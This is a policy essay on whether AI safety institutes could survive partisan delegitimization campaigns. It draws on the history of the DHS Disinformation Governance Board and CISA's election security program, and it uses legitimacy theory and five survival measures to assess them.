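# Can AI Safety Institutions Withstand Partisan Delegitimization Campaigns?

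## What a delegitimization campaign is and what counts as withstanding one

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and develops methods for testing them. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023. By then, several American agencies and university centers that tracked false claims online or helped protect elections were already under political attack. Their critics, most of them Republicans, called the work censorship of conservatives, and over the next two years some of these bodies closed while others lost money and staff. AI safety institutes now face some of the same charges, in part from the same people. Judging whether they could withstand a similar campaign first requires defining what counts as withstanding one.

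The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, paused it in May after weeks of attacks and ended it on August 24, according to CNN (2022). The board clearly did not withstand those attacks. The Commerce Department's AI testing center is a harder case. It has survived a change of president and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials also told the reporter that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

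### Legitimacy, criticism and campaigns

The usual definition of legitimacy comes from the study of organizations. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, defined it as a general perception or assumption that what an organization does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around it. Suchman later proposed dropping "desirable" because the word invites confusion with status and reputation. That seems right, because people can dislike a tax office and still accept that it has the right to collect taxes.

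Suchman's article divides legitimacy into three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a county clerk supports a federal agency because it checks the county's computers for free. Moral legitimacy rests on the belief that the organization is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, when people understand what the organization is for and hardly think about whether it should exist. A new organization can win pragmatic legitimacy fairly quickly by being useful, but it has almost no cognitive legitimacy, so an opponent who acts early can give the public its first idea of what the organization does.

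Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, define delegitimation as an attempt to undermine a given audience's perceptions of legitimacy. A delegitimization campaign is a sustained effort to persuade the public and officials that an institution has no right to do its work. It is not obvious which audience matters most. Dellmuth and Tallberg studied international organizations and found little support for the common belief that the backlash against these organizations began with the mass public. Citizens' confidence in the United Nations, for instance, fell from about 58 percent in 1994 to 46 percent in 2014 and then rose slightly.

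The American evidence is of a different kind but is consistent with this. *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026), a Type Investigations project with MIT Technology Review, draws on nearly 30,000 X posts about a "censorship industry" or "censorship-industrial complex". Of the 13,475 accounts that wrote or shared them, 71 percent did so only once. The most prolific author was Mike Benz, a former State Department official who runs a group called the Foundation for Freedom Online. X caps its search results, so these numbers describe a sample, but they suggest that a small core of people got their ideas to the few lawmakers and appointees able to close an office.

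An institution can respond to criticism of a particular decision by reversing the decision, releasing the records or rewriting the rule. It can respond to oversight in the same way, though oversight is backed by legal powers. In June 2022, the Republican senators Grassley and Hawley (2022) wrote to the Homeland Security secretary about the disinformation board, citing whistleblower documents that they said contradicted the secretary's sworn account of the board as a mere working group. Whatever the senators hoped to achieve, anyone could check their claim by comparing the documents with the testimony.

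At a House hearing in February 2025, by contrast, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked Andrew Natsios about a slide that Benz had shared as evidence against the foreign aid agency USAID. Natsios, also a Republican, had led USAID under President George W. Bush, and he explained several times that the agency had not made the slide. Luna afterwards thanked Benz online for exposing the censorship-industrial complex. An accusation that continues unchanged after a correction is probably about something other than the corrected fact.

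Ordinary policy reversals are harder to distinguish from campaigns. A new administration may drop its predecessor's programs without denying that anyone had the right to run them. The EI-ISAC is a center through which election offices share warnings and security services. In March 2025, an official at CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within DHS, wrote in a letter quoted by the magazine Governing that the center "no longer supports Department priorities". An official could use that sentence to end any program, but the context gives reason to suspect a campaign. On the first day of his second term, President Trump had signed an order accusing the Biden administration of trampling on free speech, and officials went on to close offices in the name of ending censorship. The connection is an inference from that context and can be wrong in a particular case.

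None of this settles whether the critics are right, since a campaign can carry a true criticism, and successful ones usually do. David Millar, a longtime intelligence official who taught diplomats to recognize propaganda, told reporters at Type Investigations that the best campaigns are "seldom just complete lies" and more often exaggerate something that happened. Social media platforms removed some conservative posts and accounts, at times too eagerly, and parts of the federal government encouraged them to act on claims about covid-19. The disinformation board's critics included civil liberties advocates and current and former officials, and one of their complaints was that its mission was unclear, as AllSides' *DHS Folds Disinformation Board After Criticism Over Threat to Free Speech* (2022) records. A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason found it ironic that researchers who had worked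 closely with the government complained of being silenced when Congress was asking, fairly, how much of their work taxpayers had funded.

The two sides tend to talk past the possibility that the federal government encouraged some removals without there being a vast coordinated censorship network. Nina Jankowicz, whom DHS had chosen to lead the disinformation board, told a House subcommittee that the censorship-industrial complex is "a fiction" (Jankowicz (2025), in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz*). John Solomon, a conservative journalist who was early to use the phrase, told Type Investigations that federally encouraged censorship "happened". Defenders are also tempted to treat every complaint as part of a campaign, because the institution then never has to answer any of them.

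### The usual course of a campaign

Campaigns against American disinformation and election bodies have tended to run through the same stages, beginning with a hostile description. In February 2023, Margot Cleveland set out the idea of a "Censorship Complex" of agencies, universities, companies and nonprofits in the conservative outlet The Federalist. The phrase borrows from President Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex, and Taibbi's *Report on the Censorship-Industrial Complex* opens with Eisenhower's speech before listing 50 organizations. Once people accept such a label, they treat ordinary activity as evidence of censorship. For example, Benz's foundation has classed media literacy lessons and nonprofit journalism as hidden censorship.

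Next, the campaign targets a person, who is easier to attack than an organization. Jankowicz, who had a face and a record of public remarks, was much easier to vilify than the board. A University of Washington researcher wrote in Lawfare that she had "crossed over from researcher to subject" and faced false rumors, congressional investigations and physical threats. HIIG's *Defending Europe's disinformation researchers* (2025) describes the same tactic in Poland, where attackers posted the names, faces and personal details of staff at the research institute NASK around the 2025 election. Its author, Ben Shultz, works for a group that Jankowicz leads, so he is an interested party.

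Amplification then runs in a loop. Friendly outlets quote an activist's report, a committee cites the report, and the hearing produces clips for the outlets. Posts about the supposed complex peaked in March 2023, when the journalists Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger testified before Congress, and one post of Taibbi's testimony drew 40 million views. Benz explained the method in a 2024 talk, saying that lawmakers had taken up the cause "because everyone's already talking about it", and that the first task was therefore to talk about it.

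Formal inquiries and lawsuits follow, and they take up the target's time and money whoever wins. Clare Melford runs the Global Disinformation Index, a London nonprofit that rates websites and that a House investigation singled out in 2023. She said a subpoena for documents could be "financially crippling" and that this was the point. X sued at least three organizations that had reported on or campaigned against hate speech on the platform, and lost each case. In France, a researcher won a defamation suit over public claims about foreign influence networks but still had legal expenses.

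The institution may then lose its money or staff, and this can happen before a defense has time to work. Natsios defended USAID in interviews with Fox News and 60 Minutes, but by the end of March 2025 the administration had notified Congress that the agency would close. "They moved so rapidly", Natsios said, "we couldn't succeed."

When the target belongs to a larger institution, that institution may withdraw its support before anyone forces it to. A former employee of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse and election rumors, complained in The Salt Lake Tribune's *I study disinformation* (2024) that universities often stayed silent and so let false claims become accepted as fact. Stanford did not renew the former employee's contract. The university said the observatory's work might continue in some form, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the fate of the Stanford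 Internet Observatory means for disinformation research*, while Representative Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who had led the House inquiries, took credit for its troubles.

This sequence is rough, since stages overlap and some campaigns skip a few. It also comes from cases that mostly ended badly for the target, because closures are what reporters investigate, so we can't use it to judge how often such campaigns fail. (The Type Investigations reporters disclose that two of them had worked with Bellingcat, one of the groups that Benz's foundation attacked.) When a judge restricted federal contact with platforms and researchers in July 2023, the scholar Rebekah Tromble remarked in TRAILS's *Disinformation Researchers Under Investigation* that "we have seen this playbook before". Attacks on climate scientists are the older example, and climate science has survived them. The statistical work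 in *Global Legitimacy Crises*, a book on international organizations, also finds that a crisis of legitimacy can leave an organization weaker or stronger, depending partly on who is challenging it and how it is built.

### Five measures of survival

Survival alone is a poor test of whether an institution has withstood a campaign. *Structural Deregulation*, a Harvard Law Review article, describes how a president can undermine an agency's ability to carry out its legal mission without abolishing the agency. Moynihan (2022), in *Delegitimization, Deconstruction and Control*, separates three things that critics of the first Trump administration often conflated: attacks on the standing of public bodies, the loss of their capacity, and demands for loyalty to political leaders. Any of these can happen without the others, so it is better to ask five questions of each institution.

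- The body itself: does the organization still exist, under whatever name?
- Its work: does anyone still do the job, there or somewhere else?
- Its people: have the experienced staff stayed, and can it hire?
- Its independence: can it reach findings that its superiors dislike, and publish them?
- Its acceptance by both parties: would it be safe if the other party took power?

The answers can differ widely, as CISA shows. The agency exists and has a budget. But in a letter of September 2, 2026, two Democrats, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, wrote that the administration had removed hundreds of CISA staff and was only starting to rehire for election work (U.S. Senate, 2026). They added that CISA had paid the EI-ISAC none of the more than $39.6 million that Congress had appropriated, although an April report accompanying the budget included an instruction to resume support.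 The center now sells memberships, and poorer election offices go without them.

CISA still does part of the work, for fewer people. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that Arizona still planned to take CISA's help on Election Day. The New York Times, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), expected the agency to be "largely absent" that day, whereas in 2024 it had run a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. As part of DHS, CISA never had much independence to lose, and the March 2025 letter cited the department's priorities. The evidence on acceptance is mixed. Both parties in Congress backed the instruction to resume the work, but only Democrats signed the letter demanding that CISA obey it.

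A loss on one of these measures does not by itself prove that a campaign worked, because staff leave for many reasons and in 2025 the administration was cutting agencies of every sort. An institution can also do well on one measure and badly on another. It may keep its budget by giving up its freedom to publish, or it may close a project whose methods survive because people carry them elsewhere. Survival also does not show that an institution deserved to survive. If the critics have found a real fault, the institution should change, and it has not achieved much if it outlasts a fair complaint without doing so.

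### What AI safety institutes do and why they are exposed

Testing an AI model for danger means finding out what harm someone could do with it. In one kind of trial at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), groups such as novices attempt potentially harmful tasks with a model's help, and researchers measure how much the model improves their performance. UK AISI says that its results are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. It also cannot release some findings because they are sensitive. Other tests use fixed sets of questions, such as one on chemistry risks that Scale AI published in October 2026 through a partnership with the American center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

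The tests depend on the companies' good will. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, said the American institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI rested on President Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary promises by the companies. The Associated Press drew a contrast with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Few people now ask why the government does that. AI institutes are only a few years old, can rarely show the public their best evidence, and have no standards to enforce. The American institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also had no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee did not advance a Republican's bill to put the institute into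 law until June 2026.

An AI institute also has few direct users who would miss it, only a handful of companies and some other government offices. By contrast, all 50 states had joined the EI-ISAC by late 2018, according to Votebeat (2026), so cutting its funds hurt election officials of both parties, whose states could complain to Congress. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money, which helps but also feeds the opposite suspicion, that the testers are too close to the industry.

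AI institutes have an advantage over the election bodies because they test products, while the election bodies dealt with speech and with who had won elections. After 2020, telling the public that a claim of fraud was false meant contradicting a defeated president and many of his voters, however careful the method. Whether a chatbot can help a novice make a toxin is not a partisan question, and Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House together to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

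The difference is not absolute, because AI models produce language. Under those first agreements, the American institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements to their models, and a critic could call that the government telling a company what its software may say. The July 2023 order barred agencies from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing" platforms to remove content, a practice that lawyers call jawboning. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2024, but critics can still make the argument. It looks weak against a test for chemical weapons, but it would be much stronger against an institute that graded models on misinformation or political bias.

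## The Disinformation Governance Board, 2022

DHS paused the Disinformation Governance Board three weeks after the public learned of it. Officials had been planning the board since September 2021, and their memos and drafts are the best evidence of its purpose.

### What the charter allowed

In a memo of September 13, 2021, two senior officials, Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, gave Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas three options for organizing the department's scattered work against false information. He could leave each agency to its own methods, set up a board to write common rules, or appoint a coordinator who would also take part in operations. They recommended the board, and Mayorkas signed its charter on February 24, 2022. Senators Grassley and Hawley published the memo and drafts of the charter that June, after a whistleblower gave them the documents.

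Under the charter, agencies such as FEMA, which handles disaster relief, would continue to run their own responses to false claims. The board would review their rules, write guidance on privacy and civil liberties, and keep their efforts from conflicting. Its members were the heads or deputies of DHS offices, including the civil rights and privacy offices. The executive director, Nina Jankowicz, could take part in meetings and propose agenda items but was not a member. The board had no power to remove a post, punish a speaker or give an order to a company.

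DHS later called the board an internal working group without "any operational authority or capability". That was accurate about its powers but understated its role. Members had to ensure that their agencies followed the board's decisions, and agencies were to coordinate their funding proposals with it in advance. The board would also be the department's contact point on disinformation for companies and outside groups. Its remit included "malinformation", which CISA defined as information "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate", so the board would have had a say in how the government dealt with some true statements.

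Silvers was due to meet two Twitter executives on April 28, 2022. In draft notes for which Jankowicz was responsible, his staff suggested inviting the company to "analytic exchanges" on violent extremism and irregular migration. The senators could not tell whether the meeting took place. In a separate playbook on the war in Ukraine, officials wrote of giving technology companies information "enabling them to remove content at their discretion".

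Critics described something much more forceful. On Fox News, hosts and guests spoke of a "Ministry of Truth" that would spy on Americans, control what they said and perhaps send them to jail. The documents support none of these claims, only the narrower complaint that DHS planned regular talks with platforms about what people were saying there. Grassley and Hawley cited no case of the board asking a platform to take something down, though they asked DHS whether anyone in the department had done so.

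### Three weeks in public

On April 27, Politico's Playbook newsletter carried news of the board in its final section, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The same day, Mayorkas brought up the board at a House budget hearing and said the goal was "to bring the resources of the department together", MeriTalk reported. DHS issued a statement and turned down interviews. The next day, the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, had no details and did not know who Jankowicz was.

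By then the attack was well under way. Senator Josh Hawley demanded to know why the board had appeared directly after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter. DHS replied, correctly, that Mayorkas had signed the charter in February, but the public could not check this on the first day because the department had not published the charter. Jankowicz (2026), in *You're Wrong About Nina Jankowicz*, cites a count by the group Advance Democracy that found Fox mentioned her or the board in 70 percent of its segments over the following week.

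Mayorkas conceded on Sunday television on May 1 that officials "probably could have done a better job" of explaining the board. The next day, DHS (2022) published a fact sheet that promised Congress quarterly reports and announced a review by the department's bipartisan advisory council. On May 10, PolitiFact still found much about the board uncertain. Within two weeks of the board's announcement, 20 state attorneys general had called on Mayorkas to disband it. On the day they published their letter, two states sued the Biden administration, alleging a campaign of censorship that had culminated in the board. That suit, Missouri v. Biden, led to the July 2023 order restricting federal contact with platforms.

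DHS officials decided on May 16 to close the board, according to Washington Post reporting that CJR summarized. Jankowicz drafted a resignation letter. The officials then paused the board instead and offered her a job as a policy adviser while they reviewed its future. She resigned on May 18 anyway.

She described "constant" violent messages, including threats of death and rape. Commentators had mocked a video of her singing a Mary Poppins song with new words about disinformation, and a Breitbart writer had called her a dominatrix. The Post's sources said that DHS had failed to defend her properly, and officials reportedly told her to stop answering critics online.

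### Separating the causes

The name hurt the board immediately because it suggested that the government would govern disinformation, and speech along with it. Jankowicz, who did not choose the name, calls it "an awful name". She says the board was meant to govern the department's own responses to false claims, but few people would guess that from the name. CJR noted that even mainstream reporters and respected researchers thought it sounded Orwellian.

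The director's past remarks did damage just as early. In an April 28 letter on the House Intelligence Committee (2022) website, lawmakers cited a Daily Mail article from the day before, whose headline already included her comments on Hunter Biden's laptop and on Musk. In a letter of the same date, Hawley listed her posts criticizing Trump and a remark about "first amendment zealots", and asked whether Mayorkas had known of this record before the appointment. DHS replied by citing her qualifications but did not say whether Mayorkas had known. The qualifications were real. She had advised Ukraine's foreign ministry as part of a Fulbright program and testified to Congress and the European Parliament. It would have been hard in 2022 to find a disinformation expert who had said nothing about Trump, but the department does not seem to have prepared an answer to criticism of her remarks.

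The charter had existed for nearly nine weeks before anyone outside DHS heard of the board. Publishing it would have helped counter the wilder claims, but it would also have given critics the word "malinformation" and the clause on contact with companies. DHS had better language in its files. An earlier draft promised that the work would be "speaker-agnostic", looking at narratives and not at who spread them, but officials dropped the phrase from the later version. Silvers and Vinograd wrote in their memo that DHS should not try to be "an all-purpose arbiter of truth". The public saw neither line until the senators released the papers, after the board had been paused.

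The edited video circulated in May 2022, too late to have started the campaign. It showed part of an answer Jankowicz gave in January 2021 about Birdwatch, a Twitter pilot that let users add context to other people's posts. People shared it as proof that she wanted verified people like herself to edit tweets. Ford (2022) judged the clip out of context in *Disinformation 'Czar' Did NOT Say She Wants 'Trustworthy Verified People' Like Herself*, a fact-check for Lead Stories. In the full answer, she liked the idea of adding context instead of removing posts, expected problems in scaling it up, and said she was "not sure it's the solution". She partly endorsed the feature, but she was discussing a company's experiment more than a year before she joined DHS.

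The department took four days to send Mayorkas out to explain the board and five to publish a fact sheet, and by then "Ministry of Truth" was the common description. The Bulwark accepted that the idea might be well-intentioned but said the botched rollout inspired no confidence.

One case is weak evidence for how much each of these causes mattered, but the order of events suggests that the board's name and its director's posts set off the attack, and that DHS struggled to respond because the board had no public mandate. A dull name and a little-known civil servant as director would probably have delayed the attack, but they would not have satisfied the attorneys general, who wrote that the board threatened free speech "by its very existence".

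### The critics' case and the replies

The principled objection is that a government should not rule on which political claims are true. Grassley and Hawley pointed out that the First Amendment protects false opinions as well as true ones. In their memo, Silvers and Vinograd had limited the department to areas with "clear, objective facts", but nobody had said who would decide when a fact was clear. Their examples of disinformation included claims about the validity of elections and the effectiveness of masks, which Americans were arguing about at the time.

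Republicans were not the board's only critics. The American Civil Liberties Union said DHS had not explained the board's scope or why it was needed, and described itself as "generally skeptical of the government arbitrating truth and falsity". The Knight First Amendment Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Protect Democracy wrote to Mayorkas on May 3, and Protect Democracy (2022) welcomed the July advice to drop the board. CyberScoop's *DHS plans to overhaul disinformation efforts to ‘increase trust with the public’* reported that scholars of disinformation worried that partisans could manipulate any official system for labeling falsehoods. The writer Joe Bernstein thought the board had faced a bad-faith campaign and was also "a horribly misconceived and underthought fiasco".

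The department replied that it had been doing this work for nearly ten years. FEMA corrected false reports about drinking water and shelters after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and border officials rebut smugglers who tell migrants that the border is open. The Trump administration's DHS had dealt with online misinformation too. Any agency that corrects a rumor must first decide that it is false, and it is hard to see whose freedom suffers when FEMA says which shelters are open. This record is a good reply to the charge that the board was something new and sinister. It is a weaker reply to the civil liberties groups, because correcting a rumor in the agency's own name is different from telling a platform which of its users are spreading one. The board's charter covered both kinds of work without separating them.

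In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Jankowicz said at the time that people should view it as a "Trump campaign product". By 2022 several news organizations had authenticated material from it. Grassley and Hawley also cited her 2016 posts repeating a since-debunked claim that Trump had a secret server for communicating with a Russian bank. They cited a 2020 post, too, in which she praised a podcast with Christopher Steele, who compiled a discredited dossier on Trump. They asked how the board could have worked properly if its director could not recognize disinformation.

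Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Hawley also quoted a post in which Jankowicz mentioned 50 former officials who thought the laptop was a Russian operation, but she was recounting an exchange between Biden and Trump in their last debate. The "campaign product" remark had some basis, since Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani had given the material to the newspaper, but later evidence undercut it as a judgment on whether the emails were genuine. Her defenders can point out that the executive director had no vote and would not have ruled on anyone's posts. But Silvers and Vinograd had written that the department must protect this work "from perceptions of politicization", and by that standard she was a poor choice, however well qualified.

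### The review and the end of the board

Mayorkas had asked two members of the advisory council to lead its review: Michael Chertoff, who was Homeland Security secretary under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general. In July their subcommittee reported that there was "no need for a Disinformation Governance Board", and Republicans declared victory (The Washington Times, 2022). The full council agreed unanimously on August 24, and DHS terminated the board that day.

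The council still wanted DHS to get better at detecting and countering false claims that interfered with the department's own work. Officials "don't have a red pencil to correct everything in the world", Chertoff said, in remarks quoted by The Washington Times. Silvers and Vinograd had given similar advice a year earlier. Two weeks before the council's vote, the department's inspector general had published *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022), so the lack of coordination that the board was meant to fix remained when the board closed.

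The review provides a respectable reason for the closure, but it does not show that the board would have failed on its merits without the campaign. Officials had decided in May to close the board, two months before the subcommittee reported.

### The suit against Fox News

Jankowicz sued Fox News and its parent company for defamation in 2023. She argued that Fox had falsely told viewers that she intended to censor them, that DHS had fired her, and that she wanted verified users to edit other people's tweets. Judge Colm Connolly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware dismissed the case, *Nina Jankowicz v. Fox News Network, LLC, and Fox Corporation*, in July 2024. He held that many of the statements were about the board, not her, and that most of the rest were opinion.

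Connolly went further. Quoting the charter and a dictionary, he wrote that the board was "formed precisely to police information" and that people could fairly call its aim a form of censorship. This argument relied heavily on the dictionary, since one of the senses of "police" he cited was simply to regulate or keep in order. His better point was that many citizens would feel pressure to keep quiet if a government body that coordinated with companies labeled their speech misinformation. Jankowicz's own lawyers had answered "perhaps" to a similar suggestion.

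Jankowicz appealed and lost again in September 2025. Restrepo (2025), in *Nina Jankowicz v. Fox News Network LLC*, wrote for a three-judge panel that "censorship", as Fox used it, was too imprecise to be provably true or false. The panel treated those statements as opinion, so it did not need Connolly's view that they were substantially true. It also found that her departure had the same "gist and sting" as a firing and that she had expressed approval of Birdwatch.

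The case ended before either court heard evidence about what the board had done, so the rulings do not establish that the board censored anyone, though critics can easily present them that way. The rulings also show how little defamation law can do for an institution under attack. American courts are wary of letting officials sue over criticism of the government, and showing an official's photograph on screen does not turn an attack on an agency into an attack on that official.

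### What was left

The board did not survive, and nobody revived it under another name. It had no independence because no statute established it, and the DHS secretary who created it could dissolve it. Its members were officials with other posts at DHS, so the main loss of staff was Jankowicz. She now runs the American Sunlight Project (Rupar and Benson, 2026, *Nina Jankowicz on the golden age of disinformation*). The board never had the support of both parties. Within weeks, House Republican leaders proposed a bill to abolish it, and the civil liberties groups that might have defended a better-designed body also wanted it gone.

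Closing the board did not end the suspicion either. Ari Fleischer, a former press secretary to George W. Bush, said on Fox that he did not believe in the pause or the resignation. DHS helped sustain such doubts. More than a year after the closure, the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation complained in *4 outstanding questions the federal government needs to answer* that the department was still withholding whole documents and had blacked out text in the foundation's copies that it had released to the two senators.

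The department's other work on disinformation continued after the board closed. In October 2022 The Intercept, in an investigation excerpted in AllSides' *Truth Cops* (2022), used leaked and public documents to describe a quiet expansion of DHS efforts to influence technology platforms. Reason took this as evidence against Jankowicz's assurance that the board would not have policed speech, although the contacts with platforms had begun before the 2020 election, well before the board existed. The campaign had closed the board that was supposed to write civil liberties rules for the agencies doing this work. An internal board chaired by the department's own officials might have written weak rules, but after August 2022 the agencies did not have even those.

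## CISA's election security work, 2017–2026

CISA looked much harder to close than DHS's disinformation board, which DHS had wanted to coordinate CISA and other agencies. Congress had created CISA in 2018, and thousands of election offices, in states run by both parties, used services it provided or paid for. It had also won over state officials who at first wanted nothing to do with it. The agency has survived the campaign against it, but with about a third fewer staff and little of its election program left.

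### How the states came to accept federal help

On January 6, 2017, two weeks before the Obama administration left office, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson added election systems to the government's list of critical infrastructure, alongside dams, banks and nuclear reactors. Owners of listed infrastructure get priority when they ask DHS for security help. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017), Johnson acknowledged that many state and local officials opposed the step, but said it did not mean "a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion" and that DHS would help only the states and counties that asked.

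The promise reassured few of them. Three days later the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2017), whose members are the states' chief election officials, called the designation "legally and historically unprecedented". In February the association passed a bipartisan resolution asking the new administration to rescind it. Alex Padilla, then California's top election official, said the designation "raises important questions" in *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (California Secretary of State, 2017). Nine years later Padilla, by then a senator, co-signed the letter demanding that DHS fund the program that grew out of the designation.

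The Trump administration kept the designation, and in 2018 Trump signed the law that turned DHS's cybersecurity office into CISA. Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* gives much of the credit for the states' change of mind to Chris Krebs, the agency's first director, and Matt Masterson, its top election security official. They said at conference after conference that the states ran elections and that federal help was voluntary. CISA would scan an election office's network, inspect its buildings or run a simulated emergency, but only on request. It also brought in companies such as Microsoft and Facebook to tell election officials what they knew about foreign interference.

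Matt Crane, a county clerk in Colorado in 2017, had feared that the agency would go too far. The "clear lines in the sand" that Krebs and Masterson drew won him over, and after his term ended he worked for CISA as a contractor. Johnson's limits would have meant little if his successors had ignored them, but clerks could check by requesting one scan, reading the results and seeing whether any new federal rule followed.

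The help was also useful. In 2018 the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, used DHS money to open the EI-ISAC, the center through which election offices share warnings. It signed up 1,447 members in its first year, according to EI-ISAC's *2018 at a Glance* (2019), and sent election offices 3,389 notices that called for action. All 50 states joined. The *CIS 2018 Year in Review* (2019) called it the fastest-growing center of its kind in history, though the Center for Internet Security was describing its own program. StateScoop's *The Election Infrastructure-ISAC wants to ‘reintroduce’ itself* reported that it had more than 3,400 members by mid-2022, in a community that had once been skeptical.

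Membership was free. That mattered most to small offices with no computer staff of their own, but it also means that the numbers show how many people wanted a free service and not how many would fight for it. CISA's direct help was substantial too. The Brennan Center's *How the Federal Government Is Undermining Election Security* (2025) counts more than 700 cybersecurity assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024, and nearly 1,300 physical security assessments ahead of the 2024 election. (The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has sued over Trump's March 2025 order on elections.)

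### Securing systems, correcting rumors and reporting posts

Most of CISA's election work consisted of these scans, inspections, drills and warnings. Complaints about them tended to be technical. Gabriel Sterling, a Republican who was a senior official in the Georgia secretary of state's office, had long disliked how the agency disclosed weaknesses in voting equipment, but he told Votebeat that under Krebs it had "focused on what they could do well".

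CISA also rebutted false claims about the voting under its own name, on a web page called Rumor Control that it set up in 2020. ProPublica reported that the agency's officials also gave the Trump White House research disproving many theories that someone had hacked the election. People who spoke to ProPublica said that after the vote, Attorney General William Barr called in CISA's specialists and senior FBI officials to ask whether a hack was possible.

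CISA's third activity, during the 2020 election, was helping state and local officials report false claims about voting to social media companies. These contacts sometimes led to requests that a company remove a post. People could keep posting after Rumor Control contradicted them, and readers could compare the two accounts, but someone whose post CISA passed to a platform might lose it without ever learning that the government was involved.

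This third activity drew the charge of censorship. The critics' best argument is a legal one, that Congress set up CISA to protect computer networks and physical infrastructure, and a false post about a ballot count damages neither. Jen Easterly, the agency's director under President Biden, once spoke of "our cognitive infrastructure" and called resilience to misinformation "incredibly important", in a remark quoted by InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups and nonprofits. If people's beliefs count as infrastructure, it is hard to say what speech about elections would fall outside the agency's remit. Another difficulty is that most secretaries of state win office in partisan elections, so a complaint about a post could come from the official it criticized and reach the company with a federal department's backing.

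CISA's former leaders reply that it never censored anyone and only helped states notify companies, as SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Two Cybersecurity Efforts, Including One for Elections* reported. The companies made their own decisions. The work also has a plausible link to infrastructure, since a post that gives the wrong voting date can keep people from the polls, just as a crashed website can. But that defense is much stronger for false claims about when and how to vote than for disputed claims about fraud. The Supreme Court left the censorship question open in 2024 when it ruled that the plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri had no standing to sue.

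The critics had a fair point about CISA's reporting of posts to platforms, and a more cautious agency would have left the states to write to the platforms themselves. A CISA spokesman went much further, telling Votebeat that under Biden the agency was "performing duties outside of its statutory authority – to include electioneering and censorship". Electioneering means campaigning, and there is no public evidence that CISA campaigned for anyone. The agency reviewed its own election work in early 2025 but said it did not plan to release the results, so outsiders cannot check the findings.

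By then CISA had largely given up the practice its critics disliked most. The day before the 2022 midterms, a Washington Post headline described the agency as "taking a hands-off approach to election lies on Twitter". It stepped back further after a 2023 House report accused it of unfairly censoring speech, according to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms*. Stepping back did not protect the employees who had done this work. In March 2025 the agency said it was taking "appropriate actions" against them, and those actions were part of much larger cuts.

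### From Krebs's firing to the cuts of 2025

Trump's conflict with CISA began before the dispute over censorship. In November 2020 the agency published a joint statement in which federal, state and industry officials called that month's election the "most secure" in American history. Trump, who falsely claimed to have won, fired CISA's director, Chris Krebs, within days. In April 2025, more than four years later, he ordered the Justice Department to review Krebs's conduct in office. According to the Brennan Center, the presidential memorandum accused Krebs of misconduct for denying that the election had been rigged. CISA had published the same denials on its Rumor Control website.

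By the time of that memorandum, the election program had mostly stopped. NPR (2025) reported in February that the administration had put on leave CISA employees who worked against foreign disinformation and a team of ten regional election security advisers, who helped state and local offices use the agency's services. The advisers' work had little to do with what people posted online. About 130 CISA workers, including the election security advisers, lost their jobs in the first round of the administration's wider cuts to the federal workforce, according to the Brennan Center.

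In a March 4 letter to Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees elections, CISA (2025) said it had paused all election security activities during a review. It had already reviewed its work on "mis-, dis-, and mal-information" under Trump's order on censorship, and was now reviewing the rest of its election work to bring it into line with its "statutory authorities". It said election offices could still get assessments, incident planning and exercises on the same terms as any other kind of infrastructure. But Arizona's secretary of state's office described hearing little from CISA, which had pulled out of a tour of two northern counties in mid-February and went on to miss visits to eight of the state's 15 counties.

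The same letter ended federal money for the EI-ISAC. Its parent nonprofit also ran the Multi-State ISAC, a wider sharing center for state and local governments, and CISA soon cut funding for that center too. The cuts came to about $10 million a year, out of $27 million that the nonprofit had received from CISA in fiscal 2024, according to Votebeat's *Election officials face limited options as federal security resources fall away*. The agency called the work "duplicative" and declined to say what it duplicated. On February 21, the executive board of the secretaries of state's bipartisan association had written to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, asking her to keep the services going. Noem's reply, dated March 7, assured them that election offices could still use the Multi-State ISAC, but CISA announced the cut to that center four days later.

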